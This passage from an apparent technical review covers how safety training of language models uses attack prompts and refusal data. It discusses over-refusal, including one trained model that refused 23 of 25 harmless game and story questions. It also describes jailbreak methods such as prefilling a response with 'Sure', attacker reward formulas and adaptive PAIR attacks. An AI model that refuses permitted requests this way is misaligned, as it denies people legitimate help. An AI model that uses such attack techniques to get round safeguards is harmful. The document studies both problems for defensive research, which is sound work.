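For the transfer test, the team collected 1,024 prompts with each of six methods. Two methods never attacked the acquisition model. One showed the attacker five harmful prompts from public datasets and asked for another, and the other fine-tuned the attacker on such prompts. The remaining four trained the attacker on the acquisition model's responses. The team then fine-tuned nine other models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, on each set. Each model wrote its own refusals, so only the prompts were reused.

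The table shows defence rates in per cent, averaged over the three successors in each family and over all nine.

| Source of the training prompts | Qwen2.5 1.5B (acquisition model) | Larger Qwen models | Llama models | Gemma models | All nine successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker prompted with examples | 49.2 | 76.1 | 62.5 | 87.3 | 75.3 |
| Attacker fine-tuned on examples | 62.1 | 76.3 | 62.7 | 87.7 | 75.6 |
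| REINFORCE | 87.7 | 69.3 | 60.8 | 88.0 | 72.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 88.5 | 69.7 | 65.6 | 87.8 | 74.4 |
| GFlowNet | 89.3 | 65.9 | 75.5 | 88.5 | 76.6 |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.6 |

The example-based prompts in the first row are the closest here to a random sample from a pool of harmful requests, because they were not selected by whether a model failed on them. GFlowNet prompts beat them by 40 points on the acquisition model, but by an average of only 1.3 points on the nine successors. That advantage came entirely from Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted 99.7% of attacks after training on GFlowNet prompts and 64.5% after training on the example-based ones. On the other eight successors, GFlowNet prompts did 2.9 points worse on average.

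The GFlowNet prompts did worst on the larger Qwen models, even though these belong to the same family as the acquisition model. They scored 10 points below the example-based prompts there. Tsvigun and colleagues' results might suggest the opposite, since small models in that work selected good training data for larger models in the same family. The poor result may be partly chance, because the standard deviations for GFlowNet on these models range from 11 to 17 points over three runs. Even so, almost none of the large advantage GFlowNet had on the acquisition model remains.

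The Active Attacks prompts lost less than a point on average when the model changed. Their lowest score on any successor was 97.5%, and the standard deviations were at most 2 points. The Active Attacks and GFlowNet prompts both came from attacks on the same small Qwen model, so a change of model can't be the whole reason the GFlowNet prompts transferred badly.

A likely explanation is how many kinds of attack each dataset covers. If a dataset contains mostly one kind, the successor has to generalise to the others, and models may differ in how well they do this. The small Qwen model generalised to some extent, resisting 23% of the Active Attacks prompts before any fine-tuning and 69% after training on GFlowNet prompts alone. Some of the successors may have generalised less. A dataset with examples of most kinds of attack requires less generalisation. Wallace and colleagues' experiment with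 ALBERT is consistent with this, though retraining the acquisition model had a much smaller effect there.

### What the transfer scores leave open

The transfer table has no results for the successors before fine-tuning, so the low scores are hard to interpret. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, resisted 61.9% of attacks after training on GFlowNet prompts, which would be a large improvement from a baseline of 40% but a decline from 75%. The team gives results before fine-tuning only for the models it attacked directly. On the small Qwen model, the example-based prompts raised the defence rate by just 3.6 points, from 45.6% to 49.2%.

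The test attacks are a bigger problem, because they came from the same six methods, and all the attackers that were trained had been trained against the small Qwen model. A weakness that only Gemma has would be missing from both the training prompts and the test. The origin of the attacks can matter a great deal, as the results for Gemma 3 4B show. After training on example-based prompts, it resisted 84.6% of the attacks collected with Qwen. When the team ran the attackers against Gemma itself, the same kind of training gave a defence rate of 44.1%. Llama 3.2 3B showed the opposite pattern, with 51.3% on the attacks from Qwen and 65.5% on attacks developed against it. The 98.6% average therefore measures resistance to attacks found on Qwen. The crowdworkers in 2022 had attacked the fine-tuned successors, but Yun and colleagues did not run new attackers against theirs.

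When the test prompts come from the methods being compared, the test also favours whichever method wrote similar prompts for training. The detailed results for the small Qwen model allow a rough estimate of this effect. With the Active Attacks prompts removed from the test, the model trained on them still resists 99.3% of the rest, and the model trained on GFlowNet prompts rises from 89.3% to 93.4%. Including the Active Attacks prompts in the test therefore accounts for about 4 of the 10 points between the two methods. The team didn't publish the same breakdown for the successors.

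The team used one classifier, Llama Guard 2, both to reward the attackers and to judge whether the successors resisted attacks. If it doesn't recognise some kind of harm, attackers get no reward for eliciting it, and successors' scores don't fall when they produce it. The team repeated the search with a different classifier and again found varied attacks, but this doesn't check the transfer scores. The responses were also no longer than 30 tokens, which is enough to recognise most refusals but not to tell whether a response that opens with a warning goes on to help.

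Over-refusal could also explain part of the result. A successor that refused anything remotely suspicious would score close to 100% on this test, and fine-tuning on a broad set of attack prompts might teach it to do so. The fine-tuning data consisted only of attack prompts and refusals, with no harmless requests to balance them. The team checked that fine-tuning had not damaged the small Qwen model's scores on six general benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 43.2% before and 43.6% after. But questions about school subjects or everyday reasoning don't resemble harmful requests, so a model could answer them all and still refuse a nurse who asks about drug doses.

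### New kinds of attack on the same model

Yun and colleagues changed the model and kept the attacks the same. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse, training Llama 3.1 8B on attacks found by one method and testing it on attacks found by five other methods.

In CHASE, an attacker rewrites harmful requests without having seen any examples of known attacks. Its reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

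$$R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}}.$$

The first score measures how specific and convincing the model's response is, and is zero if the model refuses. The second measures whether the response still fulfills the original request. If the attacker turns the request into something harmless, the response might score 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The average would be 0.5, a fairly good reward, but the product is only 0.09.

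The researchers collected about 800 rewrites that had worked on the Llama model and combined them with about 800 of the original requests, most of which it already refused. They trained the model on both sets with reinforcement learning, after which it refused 48% of the successful rewrites. They then fine-tuned it on the best of its own refusals, adding refusals from another model where it had produced none. The fine-tuning data also included ordinary harmless instructions.

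For the test, they used a measure called StrongREJECT, which gives partial credit for how useful a harmful response is:

$$SR = (1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}.$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ and $s$ are ratings from 1 to 5 of how convincing and how specific the response is. A vague response with ratings of 2 and 1 scores 0.125, and a fully convincing and specific one scores 1. The mean score fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272.

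As a control, the researchers repeated the training with prompts from PAIR, a published attack method, in place of the CHASE rewrites. The mean score fell by only 28.6%. The resulting model defended well against PAIR but much less well against methods that work differently. Because the model and the training procedure were the same, the difference must come from the training attacks. This supports the idea that a wider range of attacks generalises better, although the two sets may also have differed in difficulty.

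The improvement was uneven. Scores under PAIR, which adapts to the model's refusals over several turns, fell by only 20% to 28%. On one of the two sets of test requests, attacks using translation into less common languages became more effective, though their score was still low (0.115, up from 0.040). StrongREJECT scores were also part of the attacker's reward, so this experiment partly shares the weakness of using one judge for both reward and evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B was both the model attacked and the model trained, so the results don't show whether the rewrites would protect a different successor.

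The gains also came with a lot of over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the fine-tuned model answered only 44.4%. It answered 96% of the questions about public information on well-known people, but only 2 of 25 questions set in a game or a story. It refused none of 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, but the harmless examples in its training data also came from Alpaca. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, with the largest losses in tasks that required reasoning.

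Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the refusals by arguing that many real attacks use fictional settings. This may be a reasonable trade-off for an assistant with a narrow job. For a general assistant, refusing 23 of 25 harmless questions about games and stories would be hard to justify, especially when the measured benefit is a 43% lower score and some attacks still succeed.

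## Whether the safe responses should come from the model being trained

In the Active Attacks transfer test, Yun and colleagues reused only the prompts and had each successor write its own refusals. Many published safety datasets also contain responses, written by people or by another model, and developers often train on these unchanged. Refusals usually suit any model under the same policy, but a response that is correct for the successor can still be poor training data for it.

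### Prefixes the successor would not write

A language model writes a response one token at a time. Each token depends on the prompt $x$ and on the prefix $y_{<t}$, the part of the response already written. In supervised fine-tuning, the successor $S$ learns to predict every token of a given response by minimising

$$-\sum_t \ln S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If another model wrote the response, all the prefixes in this sum come from that model, but in use the successor continues prefixes it wrote itself. The prefixes can therefore differ between training and use even if the prompts show no covariate shift.

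Responses from the successor itself are on-policy, and responses from anyone else are off-policy. For a given prompt, the mismatch is a difference between two distributions over responses, $A(y \mid x)$ for the author of the data and $S(y \mid x)$ for the successor. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(A \,\|\, S) = \sum_y A(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{A(y \mid x)}{S(y \mid x)}.$$

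It is zero if both models are equally likely to write any given response, and large if the author often writes responses that the successor almost never would.

Some divergence is unavoidable, because safety training is supposed to change the model. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, separate this part from the rest. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the successor's own responses that pass a safety filter, and $S^+$ the distribution of those that pass. Any source $R$ whose responses all pass the filter then satisfies

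$$\mathrm{KL}(R \,\|\, S) = -\ln\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(R \,\|\, S^+).$$

Suppose the successor answers a harmful request with a short refusal 8% of the time and a reasoned refusal 2% of the time, and otherwise complies. Then $\alpha$ is 0.1, and making it always refuse requires a divergence of at least 2.3. Its own refusals, in their natural ratio of four to one, achieve this minimum. A teacher that writes reasoned refusals 90% of the time adds another 1.1, although all its responses are just as safe. The formula does not show whether the extra divergence does any damage, and Lee, Park and colleagues caution that divergence alone does not determine how well the trained model performs.

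Stored refusals have another gap, whichever model wrote them. If every refusal in the dataset begins with "I can't", the successor is never trained on a response that begins with "Sure" and then refuses. Suppose training lowers the chance that a response begins with "Sure" from 60% to 5%. In that 5% of cases, the successor may be no better at stopping than it was before. An attacker who can write the first words of the response, a method called prefilling, can make it begin with "Sure" every time.

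### Preference pairs with two authors

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found large differences in safety between models trained on responses from different authors. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$). The loss for a pair is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{S(y_w \mid x)}{S_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{S(y_l \mid x)}{S_0(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

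where $S_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.1 here. The loss starts at $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The team first ran supervised fine-tuning on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 50,000 general and 50,000 safety items. It then trained them with DPO, keeping the same 10,000 prompts and changing only the response pairs. The prompts came from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset whose responses come from three older models. If there were several candidate responses, a reward model picked the best and the worst for the pair.

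GPT-4o scored each model's responses to 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark on a scale of 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, with the mean over the six models in the last column.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
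| Chosen by people, from SafeRLHF | Successor's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |
| From GPT-4o | Successor's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| From a larger open model | Successor's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Best from the six models | Worst from the six models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| Best from 11 models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
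| Chosen by people, from SafeRLHF | Rejected by people, from SafeRLHF | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Successor's own best | Successor's own worst | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |

Pairs made entirely from the successor's own responses gave the lowest rate on all six models. Pairs with a stronger model's response as the preferred one and the successor's as the rejected one gave some of the highest rates. The pattern was similar when the prompts came from Anthropic's red-teaming data instead.

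The strength of the other model does not seem to matter, because the human-chosen responses came from much weaker models than GPT-4o and did equally badly. The preferred responses can't be the whole problem either. The two rows with human-chosen responses differ only in their rejected responses, yet the mean was 26% when those came from SafeRLHF and 57% when they came from the successor. Off-policy responses did much less harm when both responses in a pair were off-policy.

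General ability hardly depended on the pairs. In separate runs with 10,000 general prompts, each model's average over five benchmarks varied by at most two points between pairings. Individual benchmarks varied more. Mistral v0.3 scored 43% on MMLU after training on its own responses and 37% with GPT-4o's as the preferred ones, but the second version scored 11 points higher on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Because these runs used general prompts, they don't show whether the safety runs damaged the models' other abilities.

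The results come from a single benchmark of 100 requests, so the difference between 27% and 30% on Qwen2 could easily be chance, although the gaps of 30 or 40 points could not. The benchmark also contains no harmless requests, so it cannot detect over-refusal. The ranking of the safest methods depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues also counted attacks as successful whenever the response lacked certain stock refusal phrases. By that count, the pool of 11 models did better than the successor's own responses on five models and tied on the sixth. GPT-4o's judgments are probably more reliable, since a model can refuse without using those phrases. Still, the advantage of own responses over a well-chosen pool is less certain than their advantage over direct pairing.

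### Learning to recognise the author

Wang and colleagues think the models trained on mixed pairs learned to tell which model wrote a response instead of learning what is safe. If GPT-4o wrote every preferred response and the successor wrote every rejected one, the successor can lower the loss on all 10,000 pairs just by writing more like GPT-4o. Suppose a change of style raises the log-probability of a preferred response by 20 and lowers that of the rejected one by 20. The loss for that pair drops from 0.69 to $\ln(1+e^{-4})$, or about 0.02, and the successor can then learn little more about harm from it. If the successor wrote both responses, their styles are similar, so it has to rely more on the difference in safety to lower the loss.

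The training curves fit this account. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote one response in each pair, but fell slowly when the successor wrote both. A linear classifier could separate preferred from rejected responses almost perfectly in the mixed pairs, but not in the successor's own pairs. Across all datasets and models, safety was best when the classifier did moderately well. When it did very badly, the two responses may have differed too little in safety for the model to learn from them.

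The team then looked for the feature that revealed the source of each response. On Llama 2, pairing human-chosen responses with the model's own had given an attack success rate of 51%. Matching the average length of the two sides lowered it only to 49%, using pairs with equal relevance to the prompt gave 53%, and removing stray formatting raised it to 60%. None of these features explains the effect by itself, so the explanation rests on a correlation between separability and safety.

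The rates may also be high because nobody checked that the successor's response was worse than the other one in the direct pairings. After 50,000 safety items, the successor must already have refused some of the requests, and DPO would then have made those refusals less likely. The pools avoided this because a reward model compared the responses. Wang and colleagues describe a version in which a reward model also chooses between GPT-4o's response and the successor's. That version could help to separate the two explanations, but their full table of safety results does not include it.

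Superficial cues can also mislead models trained in other ways. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) identifies formatting and wording as an important reason why safety training of reasoning models is fragile, under both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, safety collapses when the prompt template changes.

### Refusals elicited from the successor

A model that complies with harmful requests can still write its own safety data if it is instructed to refuse. Lee, Park and colleagues put an instruction before each harmful prompt, stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. The model has already learned a good deal about harm in earlier training, and with this instruction it usually writes a refusal with its reasoning. The researchers use a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to discard any responses that are still unsafe. They then remove the instruction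 and fine-tune the model on the original prompts and its refusals, together with its ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

ThinkSafe was compared with two datasets of responses from larger models. SafeChain uses the same prompts as ThinkSafe, and STAR-1 consists of 1,000 carefully selected examples with reasoning based on a safety policy. In the table, the harmful-response rate is the mean over three tests, over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused, and reasoning is the mean score on four mathematics and science benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

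| Successor | Training responses | Harmful responses | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 26.0 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| | SafeChain | 38.9 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
| | STAR-1 | 18.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| | ThinkSafe | 5.6 | 1.2 | 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B | None | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| | SafeChain | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| | STAR-1 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| | ThinkSafe | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

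On Qwen3-8B, training on the model's own refusals clearly worked best, and training on safe responses from a much larger model made it more harmful than before. On R1-Distill-8B, a DeepSeek model, STAR-1 prevented more harmful responses than the model's own data did, but it lowered the model's reasoning score by three points and made it refuse many more harmless prompts.

These comparisons change more than which model wrote the responses, because ThinkSafe also asks for refusals and the datasets differ in other ways. A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the source model. It used ThinkSafe's method to generate data with two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, and trained each on the other's data. R1-Distill's combined rate of harmful responses and over-refusal fell by 14.3 points with Qwen's data, compared with 8.0 points with its own. But both models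 reasoned worse after training on the other's data, and Qwen lost 22.6 points. In this experiment, another model's responses could make a model safer, but training on its own responses mattered for keeping its other abilities.

The form of the responses also matters. When the team removed the reasoning from R1-Distill-8B's own refusals and left the rest of the data unchanged, the combined rate rose from 19.1% to 33.7%. Without the instruction to refuse, the model's own responses were of little use even after filtering. The team sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. Training on this data slightly worsened Qwen3-8B's rate, from 19.6% to 21.3%. A prompt that a model handles safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing this filter, but one that it handles safely 30% of the time has only a 0.2% chance. The filter therefore kept mostly prompts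 on which the model needed no training.

The instruction reduces this selection but does not remove it. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) used the same approach to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. After one attempt at each of 40,293 prompts, 8,009 still had no acceptable refusal, and the usual procedure would have dropped them. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced that number to 79. Training on the completed set cut harmful responses on three general tests from 26.3% to 0.1%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

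In another comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers to harmless prompts instead of a different model's. Over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, and the model became only slightly more harmful.

### Correcting the successor as it writes

ThinkSafe stores the successor's responses before training begins, so they become gradually more off-policy as the model changes. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, propose a method called OPSA that stores no responses at all. The successor answers each prompt during training. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, reads the prompt with an additional safety instruction and then the successor's response so far. At every token, the training moves the successor's probabilities towards the teacher's, which amounts to minimising

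$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad y \sim S(\cdot \mid x),$$

where $T$ is the teacher and $c$ the instruction. (In practice the team averages this with the divergence in the other direction.) If the successor begins with "Sure", the teacher can show it how to continue from there, which a stored refusal cannot.

If the instruction doesn't change the teacher's behaviour, there is nothing to learn from it, so the team tried 30 instructions and chose the one that turned the largest share of unsafe responses into safe ones.

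Five models were each trained on the same prompts in three ways. The safety score below is 100 minus the average of five failure rates, three for harmful responses and two for over-refusal. The last column is the average score on five reasoning and coding benchmarks. Both columns are averaged over the five models.

| Training | Safety score | Reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
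| Stored responses from a larger model (SafeChain) | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| Stored responses from the successor (ThinkSafe) | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| Corrections as the successor writes (OPSA) | 89.7 | 67.9 |

Switching from the larger model's responses to the successor's own stored refusals brought most of the gain in safety but preserved only one more point of general ability. Correcting the successor as it wrote preserved another three points. In their own experiments, Lee, Park and colleagues found that ThinkSafe reduced the models' reasoning ability little or not at all, perhaps because they trained only a small set of added weights, whereas Fu and colleagues updated the whole model.

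OPSA was strongest against prefilling. On Qwen3-1.7B, prefilling attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time after ThinkSafe and never after OPSA. On R1-Distill-1.5B, they succeeded 14.3% of the time after ThinkSafe and 3.6% after OPSA. One would expect this if the successor had learned to recover from a bad start. Against PAIR's adaptive attacks, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. On Qwen3-8B, for example, PAIR succeeded 12.8% of the time after OPSA and 8.6% after ThinkSafe.

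The teacher's corrections also become less useful as a response gets longer. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) let the successor begin a harmful response and found that the longer it had been writing, the less often the teacher could bring the response to a safe end. EOPSA therefore cuts off the successor's responses at 128 tokens early in training and allows up to 1,024 once the teacher can bring at least 75% of responses at that length to a safe end.

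EOPSA also trains on only a minority of the tokens that remain. These are tokens where the teacher changes the direction of the response, for example by preferring "But" to "The" or "check" to "make", or where it uses words such as "illegal". About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between teacher and successor, but roughly half of the divergence on those tokens was unrelated to safety, and much of that half involved punctuation, common words or details of the task.

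On Qwen3-1.7B, this left about 7 tokens per response, compared with almost 800 for OPSA. EOPSA had an average defence rate of 91.2% and an over-refusal rate of 6.2%, compared with 88.7% and 10.6% for OPSA. The model scored 61.7 on reasoning and coding after EOPSA, close to the 62.8 it had before safety training, while OPSA reduced it to 59.9. Training only on the tokens where the teacher began to examine the risk, about one for every two responses, still gave a defence rate of 89.3%.

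*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) creates its teacher by altering the successor's internal activations instead of giving it an instruction. It compares the successor's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests to extract a direction associated with refusal. Adding this direction to the activations produces a teacher that refuses everything. The method then finds the 50 tokens that the direction favours most consistently and, using 100 harmful prompts, corrects only the successor's probabilities for those tokens.

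With Qwen2.5-7B as the successor, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time after SafeSteer, down from 4.6%, and the average score on general tasks was almost unchanged (69.2 after, 68.9 before). On Llama 3 8B, which was also fairly safe already, attack success fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. The main results don't include a test of over-refusal. Such a test would be useful because the teacher also refuses harmless requests.

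All four methods depend on what the successor already knows. Lee, Park and colleagues note that a model without earlier safety training may have no suitable refusals to elicit. A poor teacher can also make the successor worse. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (2026) reports that teachers with written safety principles in their prompts tended to give short, overly cautious responses, and that the training amplified this tendency in the successor. Its remedy is to run supervised fine-tuning on the teacher first.

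Correcting responses as the model writes them also takes computing time. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee, Park and colleagues needed about 3 hours for ThinkSafe, including data generation, and 37 hours for a method similar to OPSA. The model from the longer run was about equally safe and scored 1.7 points higher on reasoning.

### Whether the training method explains the difference

Training on a stronger model's responses has made models safer in several studies, including one by Bhardwaj and Poria in 2023 and one by Bianchi and colleagues that used responses from GPT-3.5. STAR-1, a newer example, gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B a defence rate of 92.0% in Liu and colleagues' tests, compared with 70.4% for ThinkSafe, but it also made the model refuse 29% of harmless prompts.

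Bianchi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, as did STAR-1, whereas Wang and colleagues got their worst results with DPO. This difference explains part of the disagreement. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected response, so the successor cannot lower its loss by learning to tell two authors apart. It has to imitate the stronger model's refusals, and imitating their style usually involves refusing.

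But supervised fine-tuning on another model's responses can fail too. Fine-tuning on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B more harmful, and *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports a similar setback with safe refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. It suggests that the successors amplified small faults in the teacher and copied the surface form of its refusals without the reasoning behind them. Supervised training does not protect general ability either, as Qwen3-1.7B's loss of 22.6 points shows.

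DPO can work well with other models' responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models on general instructions and measured how often a judge preferred their answers to reference answers. In the off-policy pairs, both the preferred and rejected responses came from other models. The same reward model labelled all the pairs. Llama 3 gained 9.5 points from its own responses and 3.1 from other models' responses. Zephyr, which had received less training, gained 5.6 points from its own responses and 12.7 from other models' responses. After that first round on other models' responses, Zephyr gained another 12.5 points from training on its own responses, but only 3.0 from training on more responses from other models.

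Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples, including some it would rarely write, and benefits more from its own responses later. Wang and colleagues' models had all been through supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 items, so they may already have reached the later stage. As one of their comparison methods, Li and colleagues used DPO to train four already safe models on a mixture of helpfulness and safety pairs from other models. Attack success rose from 3.8% to 15.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 4.6% to 8.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, but fell slightly on the other two. Half of these pairs rewarded helpfulness, which may also have weakened the refusals.

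None of these studies separates the effect of the training method from the effect of the source of the responses. That would require training the same successor on the same prompts, with its own responses and with borrowed ones, under both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The existing results count most clearly against always preferring a borrowed response to the successor's own. The results are less clear for borrowed refusals in supervised fine-tuning, which often improve safety but can weaken reasoning or increase over-refusal.

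A successor can also learn from another model without copying its responses. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), the successor writes the responses, and a separate teacher model that learned about safety during its original training scores them. In one application, a text-only teacher with 1.7 billion parameters scored text responses from a larger Qwen model that also handles images. With this method, a developer reuses the prompts and the teacher, but the successor generates every prefix.

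## Failures that similar models share and that their data miss

A successor model can write its own refusals only to prompts that someone has collected. If none of those prompts exposes a particular weakness, the successor keeps that weakness unless it generalises from other examples, even if it writes all the responses itself.

To see which weaknesses go missing, treat each model's failures as a set of prompts. Let $F_A$ be the prompts that draw a harmful response from the acquisition model, and $F_S$ those that draw one from the successor before safety training. An attack in both sets is directly useful, but it enters the dataset only if the attacker writes it and the judge notices the harm. If $W$ contains the prompts the attacker would write, and $J$ those for which the judge recognises the acquisition model's response as harmful, the dataset can expose at most these failures of the successor:

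$$F_S \cap F_A \cap W \cap J.$$

Similarity has opposite effects on different parts of this formula. The more the acquisition model resembles the successor, the more failures they share, and the more likely it is that training the successor to refuse prompts on which the acquisition model is known to fail will be worthwhile. But if the attacker and the judge also resemble the successor, $W$ and $J$ may leave out the prompts on which the successor fails.

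Suppose all the models learned from text in which a certain kind of fraudulent investment offer mostly appears as ordinary advertising. The acquisition model and the successor would both help write such an offer. An attacker trained on the same text may never request one, and a judge trained on it may classify the response as normal marketing. The dataset then contains nothing about these offers, although both models fail on them.

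The next table follows 100 kinds of harmful request that a successor answers, using invented figures. An attacker unlike the successor writes 80% of the kinds that reach its row, and a judge unlike the successor recognises 90% of the kinds that reach its own. For an attacker and a judge similar to the successor, the figures are 50% and 60%.

| Requests remaining (invented) | All three models differ from the successor | Only the acquisition model resembles it | All three resemble it |
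|---|---|---|---|
| The acquisition model also answers them | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| The attacker also writes them | 40 | 72 | 45 |
| The judge also recognises the harm | 36 | 65 | 27 |

A similar acquisition model nearly doubles coverage if the attacker and judge are different. If they are similar as well, the dataset covers less than one collected with three unrelated models. Nobody has measured these percentages for real models, so the example shows only that similarity can raise or lower coverage.

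### Where a failure drops out

The easiest gaps to close are those where prompts are missing from the data because the acquisition model handles them safely. A team can retry stored attempts on the successor, as Lee and colleagues did with other models, or attack it directly.

A blind spot in the attacker leaves less data to work with, because the prompt was never written. Running the same attacker against the successor probably won't produce it either, and the successor then looks safe because the attacker still has the same blind spot. The problem is worse when an attacker keeps repeating one successful attack. Human attackers have blind spots too. For example, none of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers asked for harmful code.

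If the judge has the blind spot, the data include a prompt that made the acquisition model fail, but the judge labeled the response harmless. Another judge could correct the label later, although the data may contain few such prompts if the first judge also rewarded the attacker. If the first judge also evaluates the successor, as in Yun and colleagues' transfer test, it misses the failure there too.

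### Estimating what two searches missed

A team could try to estimate the number of undiscovered failures by comparing two searches. Ecologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They mark every fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in another. If the catches are independent, the share of marked fish in the second catch should be close to the share of the whole population that was in the first. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the sizes of the catches and $m$ for the number of fish in both, this gives

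$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose a model has 100 kinds of failure. Two independent searches each find 40 of them and have 16 in common. The estimate is $40 \times 40 / 16 = 100$, which is correct. Now suppose both searches can find only the same 60 failures, perhaps because they use similar attackers and judges. If each finds 40 of those 60, they will have about 27 in common, and the estimate falls to about 60.

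| | Both searches can find all 100 | Both can find only the same 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by each search | 40 | 40 |
| Found by both | 16 | about 27 |
| Found by at least one | 64 | about 53 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 60 |
| Apparent share found | 64% | 89% |
| Actual share found | 64% | 53% |

The counts do not show the other 40 failures. Worse, the searches with the blind spot found fewer failures but appear more thorough, because both found mostly the same ones.

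The estimate can be too low even if both searches could find every failure. If each search finds 70% of the 50 easiest failures and 10% of the 50 hardest, each finds 40 and they share 25 on average, which gives an estimate of 64 instead of 100. The estimate can also be too high. If the searches specialise in different halves of the failures, and each finds 60% of its own half and 20% of the other, each still finds 40 but they share 12 on average, and the estimate rises to 133. Interpreting the overlap therefore requires knowing how the searches differ.

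A third search may not solve the problem, because comparing the searches in pairs can give the same results whether or not all three share a blind spot. In the following example, a model has four equally common kinds of failure, and the table lists which of searches A, B and C miss each one.

| Kind of failure | Common blind spot | No common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
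| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both columns, each search misses half of the failures and each pair jointly misses a quarter, as independent searches would. But all three jointly miss a quarter of the failures in one column and none in the other.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the corresponding result for models that answer questions. The models' individual error rates and the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often every model is wrong at once. In one test, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model with a separate correlation for every pair predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen is a small count, so the 95% interval for the measured rate is wide (3.0% to 8.1%), but even its lower end is above the prediction.

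Question format also mattered. When Chen asked the models graduate-level science questions without answer choices, every model got the same 12.7% wrong. A panel of five language models graded the answers, so that figure could include errors that the graders share.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

Like most large studies of shared failure, Chen's study covers wrong answers rather than harmful responses. Researchers can give hundreds of models the same questions and check their answers against a key, but it is much harder to test for harmful responses this way.

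In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong. They then used a regression to estimate how this rate varied with the models' characteristics.

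| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Change if the models have the same developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Change if they have the same base architecture | Not tested | +7.6 points |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

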